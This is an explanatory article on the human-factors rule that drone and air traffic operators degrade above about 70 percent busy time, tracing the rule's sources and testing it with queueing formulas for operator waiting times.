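# The seventy-percent limit on operator busy time and its use in drone supervision

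## What does the seventy-percent rule say, and how is busy time measured?

The seventy-percent rule is a rule of thumb in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. According to the rule, a person who supervises automated systems performs worse once they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. The figure comes from research on air traffic control and process control in the 1970s and 1980s, and designers of drone systems have since used it to limit how many aircraft one person manages. How far they should rely on it depends on whether performance changes near 70 percent. The number could instead be a sensible allowance for the unexpected, or a result from a few studies that later studies repeated.

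The rule concerns supervisory control, in which a person intermittently instructs and checks automation that runs the process itself. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulation in which one person oversees four drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones fly themselves, with targets and routes planned before takeoff. The person follows their progress on a map, changes a route when a new threat area appears, and gives the commands to arm and fire. A drone circling at a holding point stays there until the person sends it on. If a drone is going to reach its target late, the person can request a later deadline, but the answer takes five seconds and a request at the last moment has no chance of approval. When two drones need a decision at once, one of them has to wait.

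Armed forces want to know how busy an operator can safely be because this affects how many people they need. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hart (2010) noted that the military then used a team to run a single unmanned vehicle and hoped to have one person run several.

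### The rule and its three readings

Cummings and Mitchell write that "operators working beyond 70% utilization experience significantly degraded performance". Utilization, or percent busy time, is the share of a stated period that an operator spends actively handling tasks. Hart's wording is almost the same. Neither statement gives the size of the loss or describes performance just below 70%, so readers can interpret the rule in at least three ways.

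The strongest interpretation of the rule is that human performance has a breakpoint, a level of utilization at which the relation between utilization and performance changes abruptly. A person would cope at 65 percent but begin to overlook things or make bad decisions at 75 percent. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, use the word "threshold" for the result of an experiment in which operators redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70 percent. Worse performance above 70 percent does not establish a breakpoint, because if errors rose by the same small amount with every extra point of utilization, people above 70 percent would still do worse on average than people below it. The same would be true for a dividing line at 50 or 60 percent. To find a breakpoint, researchers need to measure performance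 at several levels on both sides of the proposed breakpoint and see a change of slope between them.

Another interpretation is that delays become unacceptable at about 70 percent, even if the operator handles each problem as well as ever. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, as Cummings and Mitchell point out, so problems that come close together form a queue. The busier the operator, the more likely a new problem is to wait. Lee and colleagues cite air traffic control simulations from 1978 in which the average delay rose rapidly as utilization went from 65 to 75 percent. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what is waiting. A one-minute delay is acceptable for a drone circling over safe ground but not for one whose chance to fire is about to pass, so the limit is probably not the same percentage for both.

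A planning margin is a more modest idea. A designer keeps expected busy time at or below 70 percent so that the operator has the remaining 30 percent, or six minutes of a 20-minute mission, free for surprises. An engineer could adopt this margin without believing that anything in particular happens to people at 71 percent. The number has also served as a target. According to Hart, an earlier drone experiment had a utilization goal of 70 percent. Hart describes the workload in that experiment as "moderate", which fits poorly with the idea that overload begins at 70 percent.

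Each case requires different evidence. A breakpoint should appear in the quality of operators' decisions. The claim about delay concerns how long tasks wait, and the right size for a margin depends on how much unplanned work tends to turn up. Many experiments combine these things in one score. Hart's score for finding targets, for example, depends on both how many targets a participant found and how quickly. A drop in such a score could come from poor judgement or from a queue, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

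### Calculating utilization

The calculation uses service time, the time an operator needs to deal with one task once attention turns to it. The analyst adds up the service times and divides by the length of the period:

utilization = total service time ÷ total period

An operator who handles 28 tasks of 30 seconds each in a 20-minute mission is busy for 840 of the 1,200 seconds, so utilization is 70 percent.

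Very different missions can produce the same 70 percent utilization. If the 28 tasks arrive one at a time, about 43 seconds apart, the operator finishes each task before the next one comes, and no drone waits. If they arrive in 14 evenly spaced pairs, one drone in every pair waits 30 seconds. Lee and colleagues observe that 14 minutes of work and a 6-minute break give the same average over 20 minutes as two rounds of 7 minutes of work and a 3-minute break. The result therefore depends partly on the averaging window, the length of time over which the analyst calculates utilization.

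Cummings and Mitchell call utilization a "gross measure" because it lumps together different kinds of interaction. Half a minute spent confirming a routine course change adds as much to utilization as half a minute spent deciding whether to fire.

Utilization differs from taskload and workload, which people often confuse with it. Taskload is the amount of work the system imposes on the operator. Workload is the demand the operator experiences, and it can differ between people given the same taskload. Rusitovic (2015), in *How much workload is workload?*, an article for air traffic controllers, credits this distinction to Hilburn and Jorna. In the example, the taskload is the 28 tasks. An operator who needs 30 seconds for each has a utilization of 70 percent, while a colleague who needs 24 seconds is busy for 672 seconds, or 56 percent of the time. The quicker colleague may still experience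 a higher workload, perhaps because working at that speed is a strain.

Researchers use the term "workload" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies book on human factors in air traffic control, lists what various authors have meant by mental workload: the demands of the task, the effort of meeting them, the operator's performance, the operator's bodily and mental state, and the operator's own sense of effort. If workload means performance, then the statement that performance falls when workload is too high is nearly true by definition. Busy time avoids this circularity, since an observer can measure it without knowing how well the person is doing. But it is a stand-in for what the person experiences, so Donmez, Nehme and Cummings call it a "surrogate" measure of workload in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory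 Control*. To learn about the experience itself, researchers generally have to ask the operators. Hart had participants rate how busy they felt on a five-point scale, and Lee and colleagues gave theirs a standard workload questionnaire after each trial.

Hart further divides busy time into required utilization, which is time spent on tasks the mission demands, and self-imposed utilization, which is time spent on tasks the operator chooses to do. Participants in Hart's simulation supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. They had to review a new plan when the software prompted them, set up searches that a command centre requested, identify the targets the vehicles found, and approve each weapon launch. They could also choose to ask for extra plans, send vehicles to search other places, or revise the labels they had given to targets.

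The difference between required and self-imposed work affects how a 70 percent limit should work. If the mission requires only 20 of the 28 tasks in the example and the operator adds the other eight, required utilization is 50 percent and self-imposed utilization is 20 percent. In an emergency, this operator can drop the optional tasks and free up four minutes. An operator with 28 required tasks has the same total utilization but no optional work to drop. The published versions of the rule don't make clear whether the limit applies to required work or to all work. Hart writes of operators who are "tasked" beyond 70 percent, which suggests required work, while "working" in Cummings and Mitchell's version seems to cover everything the operator does.

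### Whether watching counts as being busy

A larger difficulty is that supervisors spend much of their time watching a display without touching anything. Hart counted an operator as busy when one of four windows was open (for comparing schedules, identifying a target, creating a search or approving a launch) or when the operator was reading or answering a message, but did not count monitoring. Cummings and Mitchell define utilization as time actively engaged in a task, including perception, thought and action. Checking a map for signs of trouble is surely perception, so their definition, read literally, includes at least some watching.

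Watching is part of the supervisor's job. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists the roles that the engineer Thomas Sheridan assigned to a human supervisor: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Hart's count captures instruction and intervention fairly well but doesn't capture monitoring. It may also miss planning that operators do in their heads with no window open. It can also overcount, because an operator who opens a window and then looks away continues to accumulate busy time.

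Counting time spent watching the screen as busy time can move an operator from below 70 percent to above it, even if the mission and the operator's conduct stay the same. In a 20-minute mission with 14 tasks of 30 seconds each, the tasks occupy 7 minutes, so utilization is 35 percent, half the supposed limit. If the operator also spends 10 minutes studying the screen, and 2 of those minutes overlap with the tasks, the watching adds 8 minutes because the overlap should count only once. The operator is then busy for 15 of the 20 minutes, or 75 percent.

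| What the analyst counts | Busy time in a 20-minute mission | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 14 tasks of 30 seconds | 7 minutes | 35% |
| The same tasks plus 8 further minutes of watching | 15 minutes | 75% |

There is a practical reason to leave monitoring out of busy time. The operator with 28 tasks is already at 70 percent, so counting any watching between tasks would put them over the limit. A supervisor who never looked away from the screen would score 100 percent with either one drone or four, so a measure that includes all watching cannot help a designer choose between them. But a limit found by counting only tasks applies only to systems where busy time is counted the same way. The 70 percent from such a study and a figure from a log that includes screen-watching measure different things.

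There is also evidence that watching takes effort even when the operator does nothing else. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 participants monitored between three and nine simulated automated vehicles on suburban roads modelled on Coventry in England. Their only task was to watch for vehicles that might need help and pass those on to a separate remote operator. Their awareness of the situation was best with five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven, though they could manage nine for a short time without a significant loss. A count like Hart's would have classed them as idle for most of the session, yet the number of vehicles affected their performance. The paper criticises most earlier studies for mixing monitoring with direct interaction, which may be one reason why estimates of how many vehicles a person can supervise range from two to twelve.

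Drone operators have voiced a similar concern. Aerospace America reported on research by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology in which operators looked at static mock-ups of a control station. When the mock-ups showed ten vehicles, they said that monitoring so many would significantly diminish their attention. This is weaker evidence than the Coventry experiment because it records what operators expected rather than how they performed.

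Researchers can measure watching, but it takes a lot of work. Hart filmed the participants and sorted their time by whether they appeared focused on the display, were doing something else while keeping an eye on it, or were ignoring it. The 30 usable sessions lasted four hours each, for a total of 120 hours of video. Even then, a person looking at the screen may be thinking about something else.

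### Why designers use the measure

Counting tasks is much easier because the software already registers when a window opens and closes. It can therefore log busy time without interrupting anyone or relying on the operator's opinion. An analyst can use the log to calculate utilization for any part of a session, whereas a questionnaire at the end gives one answer for the whole session.

Designers can also estimate utilization before a system exists. They need only the expected number of tasks and a service time for each, which they can take from a similar system or a short trial. If a proposed automatic planner took over 7 of the 28 tasks in the first example, the operator would have 21 tasks left, or 630 seconds of work, and utilization would fall to 52.5 percent. For missions with less regular timing, Donmez and colleagues recommend computer simulation as a cheap and quick way to compare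 designs, with busy time representing the operator's workload.

The same kind of forecast can control a system while it runs. Lee and colleagues describe automation that predicts excessive workload from the system's settings and keeps those settings within fixed limits, without checking how the operator is doing. They compare it to a governor that holds a truck to a set speed. A figure such as 70 percent is attractive here because an engineer can write it directly into the software.

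The forecasts are least reliable at predicting what operators will choose to do. Hart used an earlier study and pilot tests to plan for utilizations of 15, 10 and 5 percent, with software that prompted participants to review plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The three groups ended up about equally busy because the participants found extra work for themselves.

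## Where did the seventy-percent figure come from?

Hart's 2010 thesis states the rule in one sentence and gives three references for it. The oldest is a paper on air traffic controllers, *A Queuing Analysis of the Air Traffic Controller's Workload* (Schmidt, 1978). Another is a book by the engineer William Rouse, *Systems Engineering Models of Human-Machine Interaction*, which Hart dates to 1983. The most recent is *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), which reports the experiment with cruise missile operators.

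Hart presents the loss of performance above 70 percent as something research has already shown, and cites three references for it. Three groups of researchers probably did not each observe this in people at work, although the citations give that impression. Schmidt's result seems to concern how long tasks wait in a mathematical model, and it is unclear what Rouse's book contributes.

### Schmidt's model of the controller

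By 1963, researchers were measuring how busy air traffic controllers were. *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control* (Mogford, Guttman and colleagues, 1995), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 1963 experiment by Davis, Danaher and Fischl. Two radar controllers shared a display and handled simulated traffic at four densities, from very light to nearly saturated. They spent more time on control activities as the traffic became denser. One measure of workload was the time a controller was active, which is close to what later authors call utilization.

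Schmidt published a related model in 1976, as an aid to designing airspace. It scores a sector, the block of airspace that a controller or small team looks after, with a "control difficulty index":

control difficulty index = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + W₃E₃ + …

Each E is the number of events of one type that the analyst expects in an hour, and each W is a weight based on how long the controller takes to deal with one such event. The types included preventing a conflict between aircraft on crossing routes, handing an aircraft over to another controller, and answering a pilot's request. Schmidt set the weights using field surveys, structured interviews, video recordings and, where feasible, direct measurements of the work.

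If each weight is the time the task takes, the index gives the controller's busy time per hour. Suppose a sector has 30 handovers of 40 seconds each, 12 pilot requests of 60 seconds, and 5 crossing conflicts of 120 seconds (these numbers are invented). The total is 1,200 + 720 + 600 = 2,520 seconds of work, or 70 percent of the hour. Mogford and colleagues do not include watching the radar screen in their list of event types. Arad, who worked on the same problem in the early 1960s, had treated it as a separate "background load" that exists even when the sector is empty. The question of whether watching counts as being busy is therefore older than the drone experiments.

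A sum like this cannot show whether a pilot's request arrives while the controller is still separating two other aircraft. That requires a model of waiting, such as Schmidt's queueing model. In *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings*, another FAA report, Crutchfield and Rosenberg (2007) explain that the controller is the server in the model and the control tasks are the customers. A task that arrives while the controller is busy has to wait.

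Lee and colleagues give the fullest account of what Schmidt did with the model. Schmidt wanted to find the maximum workload a controller should be allowed, and used air traffic control simulations to establish the service times. Schmidt then compared the time the tasks required with the time available. The rapid rise in average delay between 65 and 75 percent came from this analysis.

### Calculated delay or observed error?

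In this account, the simulations supplied the task durations, and the queueing model used those durations and the rate at which work arrived to calculate an average wait. So the rise in delay between 65 and 75 percent busy time appears to have been calculated. Lee and colleagues do not mention any count of controllers' mistakes.

The server in a basic queueing model works just as well at 90 percent utilization as at 30 percent. The model leaves out fatigue, forgotten aircraft and misjudged conflicts, so higher utilization only makes the waiting longer. Schmidt's result therefore fits the interpretation that delays become unacceptable at about 70 percent, but it is not evidence that people make worse decisions above that level.

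Real controllers probably depart from such a model in more than one way. According to Mogford and colleagues, controllers switch to more economical procedures as traffic becomes more complex, to keep their workload down. If this shortens their service times, a model that keeps those times fixed will overstate the delay. But in a 1971 study, Soede, Coeterier and Stassen recorded an approach controller's actual work on 134 flights and found that the more the controller communicated with aircraft, the longer it took to transfer an aircraft to the tower's radio frequency. The study was correlational, though, and Mogford and colleagues report no level of busy time at which the delay suddenly became worse.

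Existing research on controllers' errors used other predictors. Grossberg (1989) examined 21 months of operational errors at the Chicago control centre. An operational error occurs when air traffic control causes aircraft to come closer together than the rules allow. Grossberg had 97 controllers rate how much each of 12 factors added to the difficulty of their sectors, and combined the four highest-rated factors into an index. The index correlated at 0.74 with the number of errors in a sector, compared with 0.44 for the FAA's standard complexity formula. Neither the index nor the formula measures utilization, so the Chicago data cannot show whether errors increased at 70 percent utilization.

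Models of a task have a mixed record as guides to the person doing it. Using data from 16 sectors, Jolitz (1965) found that a mathematical formula for load predicted controllers' own judgements less accurately than a measure equivalent to the number of aircraft handled per hour. Crutchfield and Rosenberg describe a later comparison by Sarno and Wickens of three models, one of which uses the ratio of busy time to time available. The models accounted for 56 to 84 percent of the variation in performance on a set of laboratory tasks, but only 12 to 42 percent in a helicopter simulation. The lower figures are more relevant because the simulation is closer to the work of supervising drones.

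Crutchfield and Rosenberg also ran their own comparison, in which a computer program controlled the traffic in two scenarios while two former controllers watched and rated the workload. The most successful models included the number of activities weighted by their priority. This is weak evidence, because there were only two raters and no person handled the traffic. But it suggests that the urgency of tasks, which a plain percentage of busy time doesn't measure, matters as well as the time they take.

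### Rouse's book

The 1983 date in Hart's reference to *Systems Engineering Models of Human-Machine Interaction* is doubtful. Catalogue records at Texas A&M University and the Slovak University of Technology both date the book to 1980, and the Slovak record lists it as 152 pages long (Rouse, 1980). In 1981, *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics* carried an item with the same title under the names of Rouse and White (1981). The entry gives only page 250, so the item may be White's review of the book, although the entry does not say so. If it is, the book can hardly have first come out in 1983.

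A later printing could explain the discrepancy, and a wrong year does not make a claim false. But authors sometimes repeat such an error when they copy a reference from an earlier paper without checking the original. The date alone is not enough to tell whether that happened here.

A more serious problem is that Hart gives no page or chapter for the claim about busy time, and the passage has not been identified. Hart's sentence implies only that Rouse's book supports a loss of performance above 70 percent utilization. Hart does not say whether Rouse measured this loss, calculated it, or took it from someone else. The book appeared two years after Schmidt's paper, so Rouse could have been citing Schmidt. Hart also does not connect the book with process control, the field that supposedly supplied part of the evidence for the figure. Without the passage, there is no good reason to credit process-control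 research with a separate finding of 70 percent.

Rouse's other work from the period includes *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior in Complex Man-Machine Systems*, written with Johannsen, which discusses queueing theory as one of several mathematical tools for describing what people do. Its example is driving a car. Johannsen and Rouse each wrote out what they would do on an imaginary trip from one's house to the other's, then asked which parts of the trip existing models could represent. They concede that many models of human behaviour had done well in limited settings but had little effect on the design of realistically complex systems.

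Johannsen and Rouse also differ from Schmidt, who treats the mind as a single server. They compare the central nervous system to a time-sharing computer, in which an operating system schedules several programs and lets urgent ones interrupt. They think it reasonable to assume that people do some things in parallel and others one at a time. A driver can steer while looking for a road sign, and a controller can presumably listen to a pilot while looking at the screen. If two tasks overlap like this, adding up their service times overstates how long the person is busy.

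None of this shows what Rouse wrote about 70 percent. But a book about engineering models could easily contain a calculated limit on busy time, and if this one does, Rouse and Schmidt may be making much the same argument. An experiment with people would add more, and the book may describe one.

### How the drone papers joined the sources

Hart's sentence is more general than Lee and colleagues' account of Schmidt. It replaces delay with "performance", which could cover errors, missed targets or slow decisions, and it replaces the range of 65 to 75 percent with a limit of 70. Seventy is the midpoint of that range, but a rapid rise in delay between 65 and 75 percent utilization does not show that problems begin at 70.

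The sentence also extends the claim to a different kind of work. Hart writes about people who supervise automation, but the controllers Crutchfield and Rosenberg describe mostly give radio instructions to human pilots. Pilots can question an odd instruction or point out that a reply is overdue, but software might do neither, so a delay that is acceptable for an air traffic controller may not be acceptable for a drone operator.

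The figure appears in the thesis during a discussion of the Yerkes-Dodson law, which originally described how arousal affects performance. Yerkes and Dodson published it in 1908, in a paper on how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of habit formation. Later authors replaced arousal with workload and drew the law as an upside-down U, with poor performance at both ends. Hart calls this curve notional and cites several critics who think it too simple. The version in the thesis runs from low to high workload without numbers, so it provides no basis for saying that performance starts to fall at 70 percent, though discussing the figure next to the curve can make 70 percent look like that point.

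Hart cites the missile paper twice more in the same discussion. It is one of the references for the claim that operators of several unmanned vehicles do worse when events come faster. Hart cites three works, including this one, for the 70 percent sentence, but cites only the missile paper for the claim that performance drops steeply at high workload.

The missile paper's co-author, Mary Cummings, supervised Hart's thesis at MIT. She also co-wrote the 2008 paper on controlling four drones, which has almost the same sentence about degraded performance beyond 70 percent. Laboratories normally build on their own results and reuse their wording, so readers should not count each appearance of the sentence in these papers as new support.

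Lee and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, tell the history a little differently. They begin with Schmidt, say the missile experiment found a "similar result", and add that the effect reappeared in a 2010 study led by Cummings, in which operators worked with planning software to control several drones. They call the finding robust. They cite a 1981 work by Rouse only on how dynamic systems behave, not as a source for the figure.

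The numbers are "similar", but it isn't obvious that the researchers measured similar things. Lee and colleagues, summarizing Schmidt, write of "the average task delay, or the workload", as if the two were the same. But workload is what the operator experiences, and an operator can be calm while tasks wait in a long queue. Equating the two understandably makes Schmidt's curve look like a finding about performance, because high workload is known to harm performance.

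### Whether three citations are three tests

The three references count as independent tests only if each measured how well people perform at different levels of utilization, used its own participants, and could have produced a figure other than 70 percent. Schmidt's paper, as Lee and colleagues describe it, does not meet the first condition. Rouse's book cannot count until someone identifies the relevant passage. Only the missile experiment remains, and its design and results need separate examination.

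Schmidt arguably deserves more credit than this. A calculation and an experiment that give nearly the same number can support each other better than two similar experiments, because they are unlikely to share the same flaws. This argument would be persuasive if the missile operators did worse because their tasks waited too long. The experiment would then confirm that the delays in the model have real consequences, though it would not show that the operators' judgement deteriorated at 70 percent. But the agreement between the two numbers could be a coincidence if the operators did worse for some other reason, such as stress.

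The agreement would also mean less if the later researchers started from Schmidt's figure, which was published 29 years before the missile paper. An experimenter who already has 70 percent in mind may divide the data there, find that people above it do worse, and report the same threshold, even if performance declines steadily as utilization rises. That possibility is a reason to look closely at how each experiment chose its levels of utilization, but not to assume that Cummings and Guerlain did this.

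The 2010 drone study had added to the human evidence by the time Lee and colleagues wrote. But it came from the same laboratory as the missile paper's co-author, and a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. Hart's thesis is not a replication, because its experiment was about having too little to do. Its 30 participants had an average total utilization of 11 percent, and the busiest reached 18 percent, so an author who cites the thesis in support of the 70 percent limit is relying on its literature review.

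## Does queueing theory single out seventy percent?

Queueing theory does not single out 70 percent. In the simplest model of one operator, the average wait rises smoothly with utilization, and the right limit depends on how long tasks can wait and how much they vary in length. The model does explain why tasks have to wait even when the operator is well short of fully busy. Schmidt's result for air traffic controllers uses the same kind of reasoning.

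### Why tasks wait when the operator has time to spare

The 28 evenly spaced tasks described earlier never had to wait. *Mind Your Knees and Queues* (Gunther, 2009) gives a similar example of a machine that wraps evenly spaced boxes on a conveyor belt. Boxes pile up only when they arrive faster than the machine can wrap them, so the wait is zero until the machine is busy 100 percent of the time.

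Now suppose 20-second tasks arrive at random, one every 30 seconds on average, so that the operator is busy 67 percent of the time. Nearly half of the tasks arrive less than 20 seconds after the previous one and have to wait. There are also long gaps, but the operator can't use them to get ahead because the later tasks haven't arrived yet.

Let s be the mean service time, ρ the utilization as a fraction, and W the mean wait. In *M/G/1 Queues*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Modiano calculates W by adding up the work ahead of a new task. If the operator takes tasks in order of arrival, this work consists of the rest of any task in progress and all the tasks already in the queue.

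The operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, so a task that arrives at a random moment has a probability ρ of having to wait for the current task to finish. The time left on the current task depends on how service times vary. A common assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. Under this assumption, the time already spent on a task does not predict how much longer it will take, and the remaining time always averages s. The current task therefore adds ρs to the average wait.

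The average number of tasks in the queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, a relation called Little's law. Each of those tasks takes s on average, and the arrival rate multiplied by s is the utilization, ρ. The queue therefore adds ρW, and the total is:

W = ρs + ρW

which rearranges to

W = sρ/(1 − ρ)

The time available to clear a backlog shrinks as ρ approaches 1, so the wait grows without limit. With a mean service time of 20 seconds, the formula gives these waits:

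| Utilization | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds |
| 60% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 47 seconds |
| 80% | 80 seconds |
| 90% | 180 seconds |

### Is there a bend at 70 percent?

Successive steps in the table add 10, 17, 33 and 100 seconds to the wait, but nothing unusual happens at 70 percent. One extra percentage point of utilization adds about 2.1 seconds at 69 percent and 2.4 at 71 percent.

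The formula is consistent with Schmidt's observation that delay rises rapidly between 65 and 75 percent. With 20-second tasks, the mean wait rises from 37 to 60 seconds over that range. But it rises from 60 to 113 seconds between 75 and 85 percent, so the higher range could equally well have been picked as the point of rapid rise.

Computer capacity planners have their own 70 percent tradition. Ley (2009), in *Does the Knee in a Queuing Curve Exist*, recalls a conference speaker who advised running systems near the "knee" of this curve but could not say how to calculate it. Ley then collected ten definitions of the knee from colleagues and other sources. On one chart, the curve seemed to turn upward at about 70 percent, but when Ley changed the vertical scale, it seemed to turn upward above 90 percent.

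Several of the definitions gave 50 percent, and others gave only the extreme ends of the curve. Two could give a figure close to 70 percent. One puts the knee where the wait is twice the service time, which happens at 67 percent. The other puts it where the curve departs from a straight line. A line fits reasonably well up to 69 percent, but only up to 57 percent if the analyst demands a closer fit. Ley concluded that both definitions depend on an arbitrary choice.

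Gunther replied a month later and disagreed with Ley that the knee is a myth, but reached the same conclusion about this curve. Gunther uses "knee" to mean a breakpoint. The evenly spaced boxes produce one at 100 percent, whereas random arrivals with exponential service times produce none. Gunther's own rules of thumb use 50 and 75 percent, because the total time from arrival to completion is two service times at 50 percent and four at 75 percent. Gunther adds that "there's nothing sacred about 70% utilization".

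### How a deadline sets the limit

A designer who wants a limit must first decide how much delay is tolerable. Six years before Schmidt's paper, Raisbeck, Everett and Koopman (1972) argued to the FAA in *Continuing Studies of Air Traffic Control Systems Capacity* that the capacity of an air traffic system has no precise meaning until someone specifies the acceptable risk and delay. Military runways can handle aircraft faster than civilian ones because the armed forces accept more danger. A busy airport can take in more aircraft for a while if it lets them circle for longer.

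For a single operator, let T be the longest tolerable mean wait. Setting W equal to T in the formula and solving for utilization gives the limit, ρ*:

ρ* = T/(s + T)

If tasks take 20 seconds each, tolerating a mean wait of 20 seconds gives a limit of 50 percent, and tolerating 60 seconds gives 75 percent. A limit of 70 percent corresponds to a mean wait of 47 seconds, or two and a third service times. That may be a sensible allowance for some missions, but the choice depends on the mission rather than the mathematics.

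The mean is a poor guide when a late response could lose a drone. For exponential service times, the probability that a task waits longer than 60 seconds is:

ρe^(−(1 − ρ)60/s)

where e is about 2.718. With 20-second tasks, the probability is about 11 percent at 50 percent utilization, 28 percent at 70 percent and 67 percent at 90 percent. At 75 percent utilization the mean wait is exactly 60 seconds, yet more than a third of tasks wait longer than that. If 60 seconds is a hard deadline, a limit based on the mean is far too generous.

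### Why uneven tasks wait longer

*Design & Implementation of Service and Queuing Systems*, a textbook chapter, warns that there is little reason to assume any particular distribution of service times before looking at the data. It recommends comparing the standard deviation of the service times, a measure of their spread, with their mean. The two are equal for exponential service times, so a large difference shows that the formula above needs a correction.

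Let c be the standard deviation of service time divided by the mean. The more general formula is:

W = sρ(1 + c²)/(2(1 − ρ))

If every task takes exactly 20 seconds, c² is 0 and the mean wait at 70 percent utilization is 23 seconds, half the exponential figure. Modiano's slides also show this halving. If c² is 4, the mean wait is 117 seconds. Lecture slides from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, plot the wait for c² of ¼, 1 and 4. At any given utilization, the wait is four times as long when c² is 4 as when it is ¼.

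A c² of 4 is easy to reach. Suppose nine out of ten tasks are routine confirmations that take just under 7 seconds, and the tenth is a difficult decision that takes 140 seconds. The mean is still 20 seconds, and c² is 4. The difficult decisions take up seven-tenths of the operator's busy time, so a task that arrives while the operator is busy has probably arrived during one of them. On average, such a task waits 50 seconds for the operator to finish the current task, plus the time needed for any tasks ahead of it in the queue.

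In drone supervision, utilization combines very different kinds of work, as Cummings and Mitchell noted. Two control stations can have the same mean service time and utilization, yet drones at one can wait five times as long as drones at the other.

### How well does the model fit a few drones?

The formulas assume an unlimited supply of tasks, so new ones arrive at the same rate however long the queue is. This is reasonable for a telephone line open to the public, but less so for four drones. If each drone can have only one request open at a time, no more than three can wait while the operator deals with the fourth, and a waiting drone makes no new requests.

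In the textbook chapter's industrial example, one worker looks after ten machines, each of which runs for an average of five hours before it jams and takes an average of one hour to repair. When eight of the ten are out of action, new jams occur at only a fifth of the rate when all ten are running. On average about five machines are out of action, which keeps the worker busy about 98 percent of the time. The unlimited model has no stable answer here, because ten running machines would create two hours of repair work every hour.

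For an operator with four drones and exponentially distributed task times averaging 20 seconds, the wait is much shorter than in the earlier table. If each drone runs for about 78 seconds on average between requests, the operator is busy 70 percent of the time and the mean wait is about 16 seconds instead of 47. When the operator is busy 90 percent of the time, the mean wait is about 28 seconds instead of 180. A limit taken from the unlimited model could therefore be needlessly strict for a small group of drones.

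There are two reasons for caution. First, the queue is short partly because drones make no progress on their missions while they wait. Second, some tasks don't come from drones. Hart's participants also had to handle messages and search requests from a command centre, which could keep arriving while the drones waited. A real mission probably falls somewhere between the two models.

Gunther finds a useful bend in systems with few sources of work, but it appears when the horizontal axis shows the number of sources instead of utilization. Ley tried to convert this bend into a utilization figure and found that the figure rose with the number of sources. The calculation gives about 79 percent for 3 users of a computer and about 87 percent for 21, the smallest and largest of Ley's cases.

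The curve also changes when operators share a queue. In the textbook chapter's example, two offices each have four people who answer telephone orders. They are busy 83 percent of the time, calls last four minutes on average, and a caller waits just under four minutes. Combining the offices leaves everyone equally busy but cuts the wait to 1.6 minutes. With one person working alone at 83 percent, callers would wait 20 minutes. A limit calculated for one drone operator therefore doesn't apply to a team whose members can cover for each other.

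### Requests that come together

Another assumption is that tasks arrive independently. A storm or a new threat could affect several drones at once, and their requests would then come in a burst. If tasks always arrive in groups of g, with exponential service times, the mean wait becomes:

W = s(ρ + (g − 1)/2)/(1 − ρ)

With 20-second tasks and 70 percent utilization, the average wait is 47 seconds if tasks arrive one at a time, 80 seconds if they arrive in pairs and 147 seconds if they arrive in groups of four.

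Automated systems can be designed in ways that send people work in bursts. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies remote helpers for driverless cars. In one arrangement, a car that cannot determine what to do sends its current state to a support centre, where software simulates several possible futures. Helpers then choose a response to each future before the car reaches it. Covering more futures makes the car safer but gives the helpers a larger batch of work at once, so the paper uses a queueing model with batch arrivals.

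One task can also lead to another. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator defends an oil platform with air, surface and underwater vehicles. The operator sends a surface vehicle to an unknown contact and later inspects the picture it takes. If the contact is hostile, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle and then orders the attack. Because each completed task leads to another, a cluster of contacts early in the mission can produce clusters of tasks later. The model represents this as a network of queues in which tasks can return to the same operator.

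Requests may even be most frequent when people are least able to answer them. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) compares rules for deciding when to use a delivery robot that may need help from hospital staff. Under one rule, 46 percent of robot missions started when no human transporter was free, compared with 18 percent under a matched random rule. Using robots to avoid late deliveries naturally has this effect, because deliveries run late when staff are busy. But the derivation assumes that the chance of the operator being busy when a request arrives equals utilization. That chance is higher for requests that tend to arrive when staff are busy, so the formula underestimates their wait.

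The load can also change during a mission. Suppose an operator has 42 tasks of exactly 20 seconds each in 20 minutes, for a utilization of 70 percent. If 20 of them arrive at 15-second intervals in the first five minutes, the operator falls five seconds further behind with each one, and the twentieth waits 95 seconds, even without any randomness. The average over the whole mission does not reflect that work arrived a third faster than the operator could do it during those five minutes.

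For this reason, Raisbeck and colleagues considered steady-load formulas inadequate for air traffic control, where a rush can build up within 30 minutes. They modelled a queue for landings and takeoffs using a month of traffic at LaGuardia airport in New York, with its daily peaks. The queue depended heavily on how far demand exceeded capacity at busy hours, and switching from constant to exponential service times made little difference. Uneven tasks have a larger effect in the steady formula, which assumes that the load never changes. The study also did not test service times as uneven as a c² of 4. For a drone mission with sharp peaks, the timing of the work may matter more than moderate differences in task length.

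### Choosing what to do first

Operators don't have to take tasks in order of arrival. Suppose an operator spends 20 percent of the time on urgent tasks and 50 percent on routine ones, and each task takes 20 seconds. If the operator always finishes the current task and then takes urgent tasks first, urgent tasks wait 17.5 seconds on average and routine ones wait 58 seconds. The average over all tasks is still 47 seconds, so this ordering only shifts waiting from urgent tasks to routine ones.

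If the operator drops routine work as soon as something urgent arrives, the urgent wait falls to 5 seconds. This assumes the operator can resume the interrupted task where it stopped, without taking time to remember what it was about, which a person is unlikely to manage every time. Still, a sound system of priorities can make 70 percent utilization safe for urgent work when first come, first served would not.

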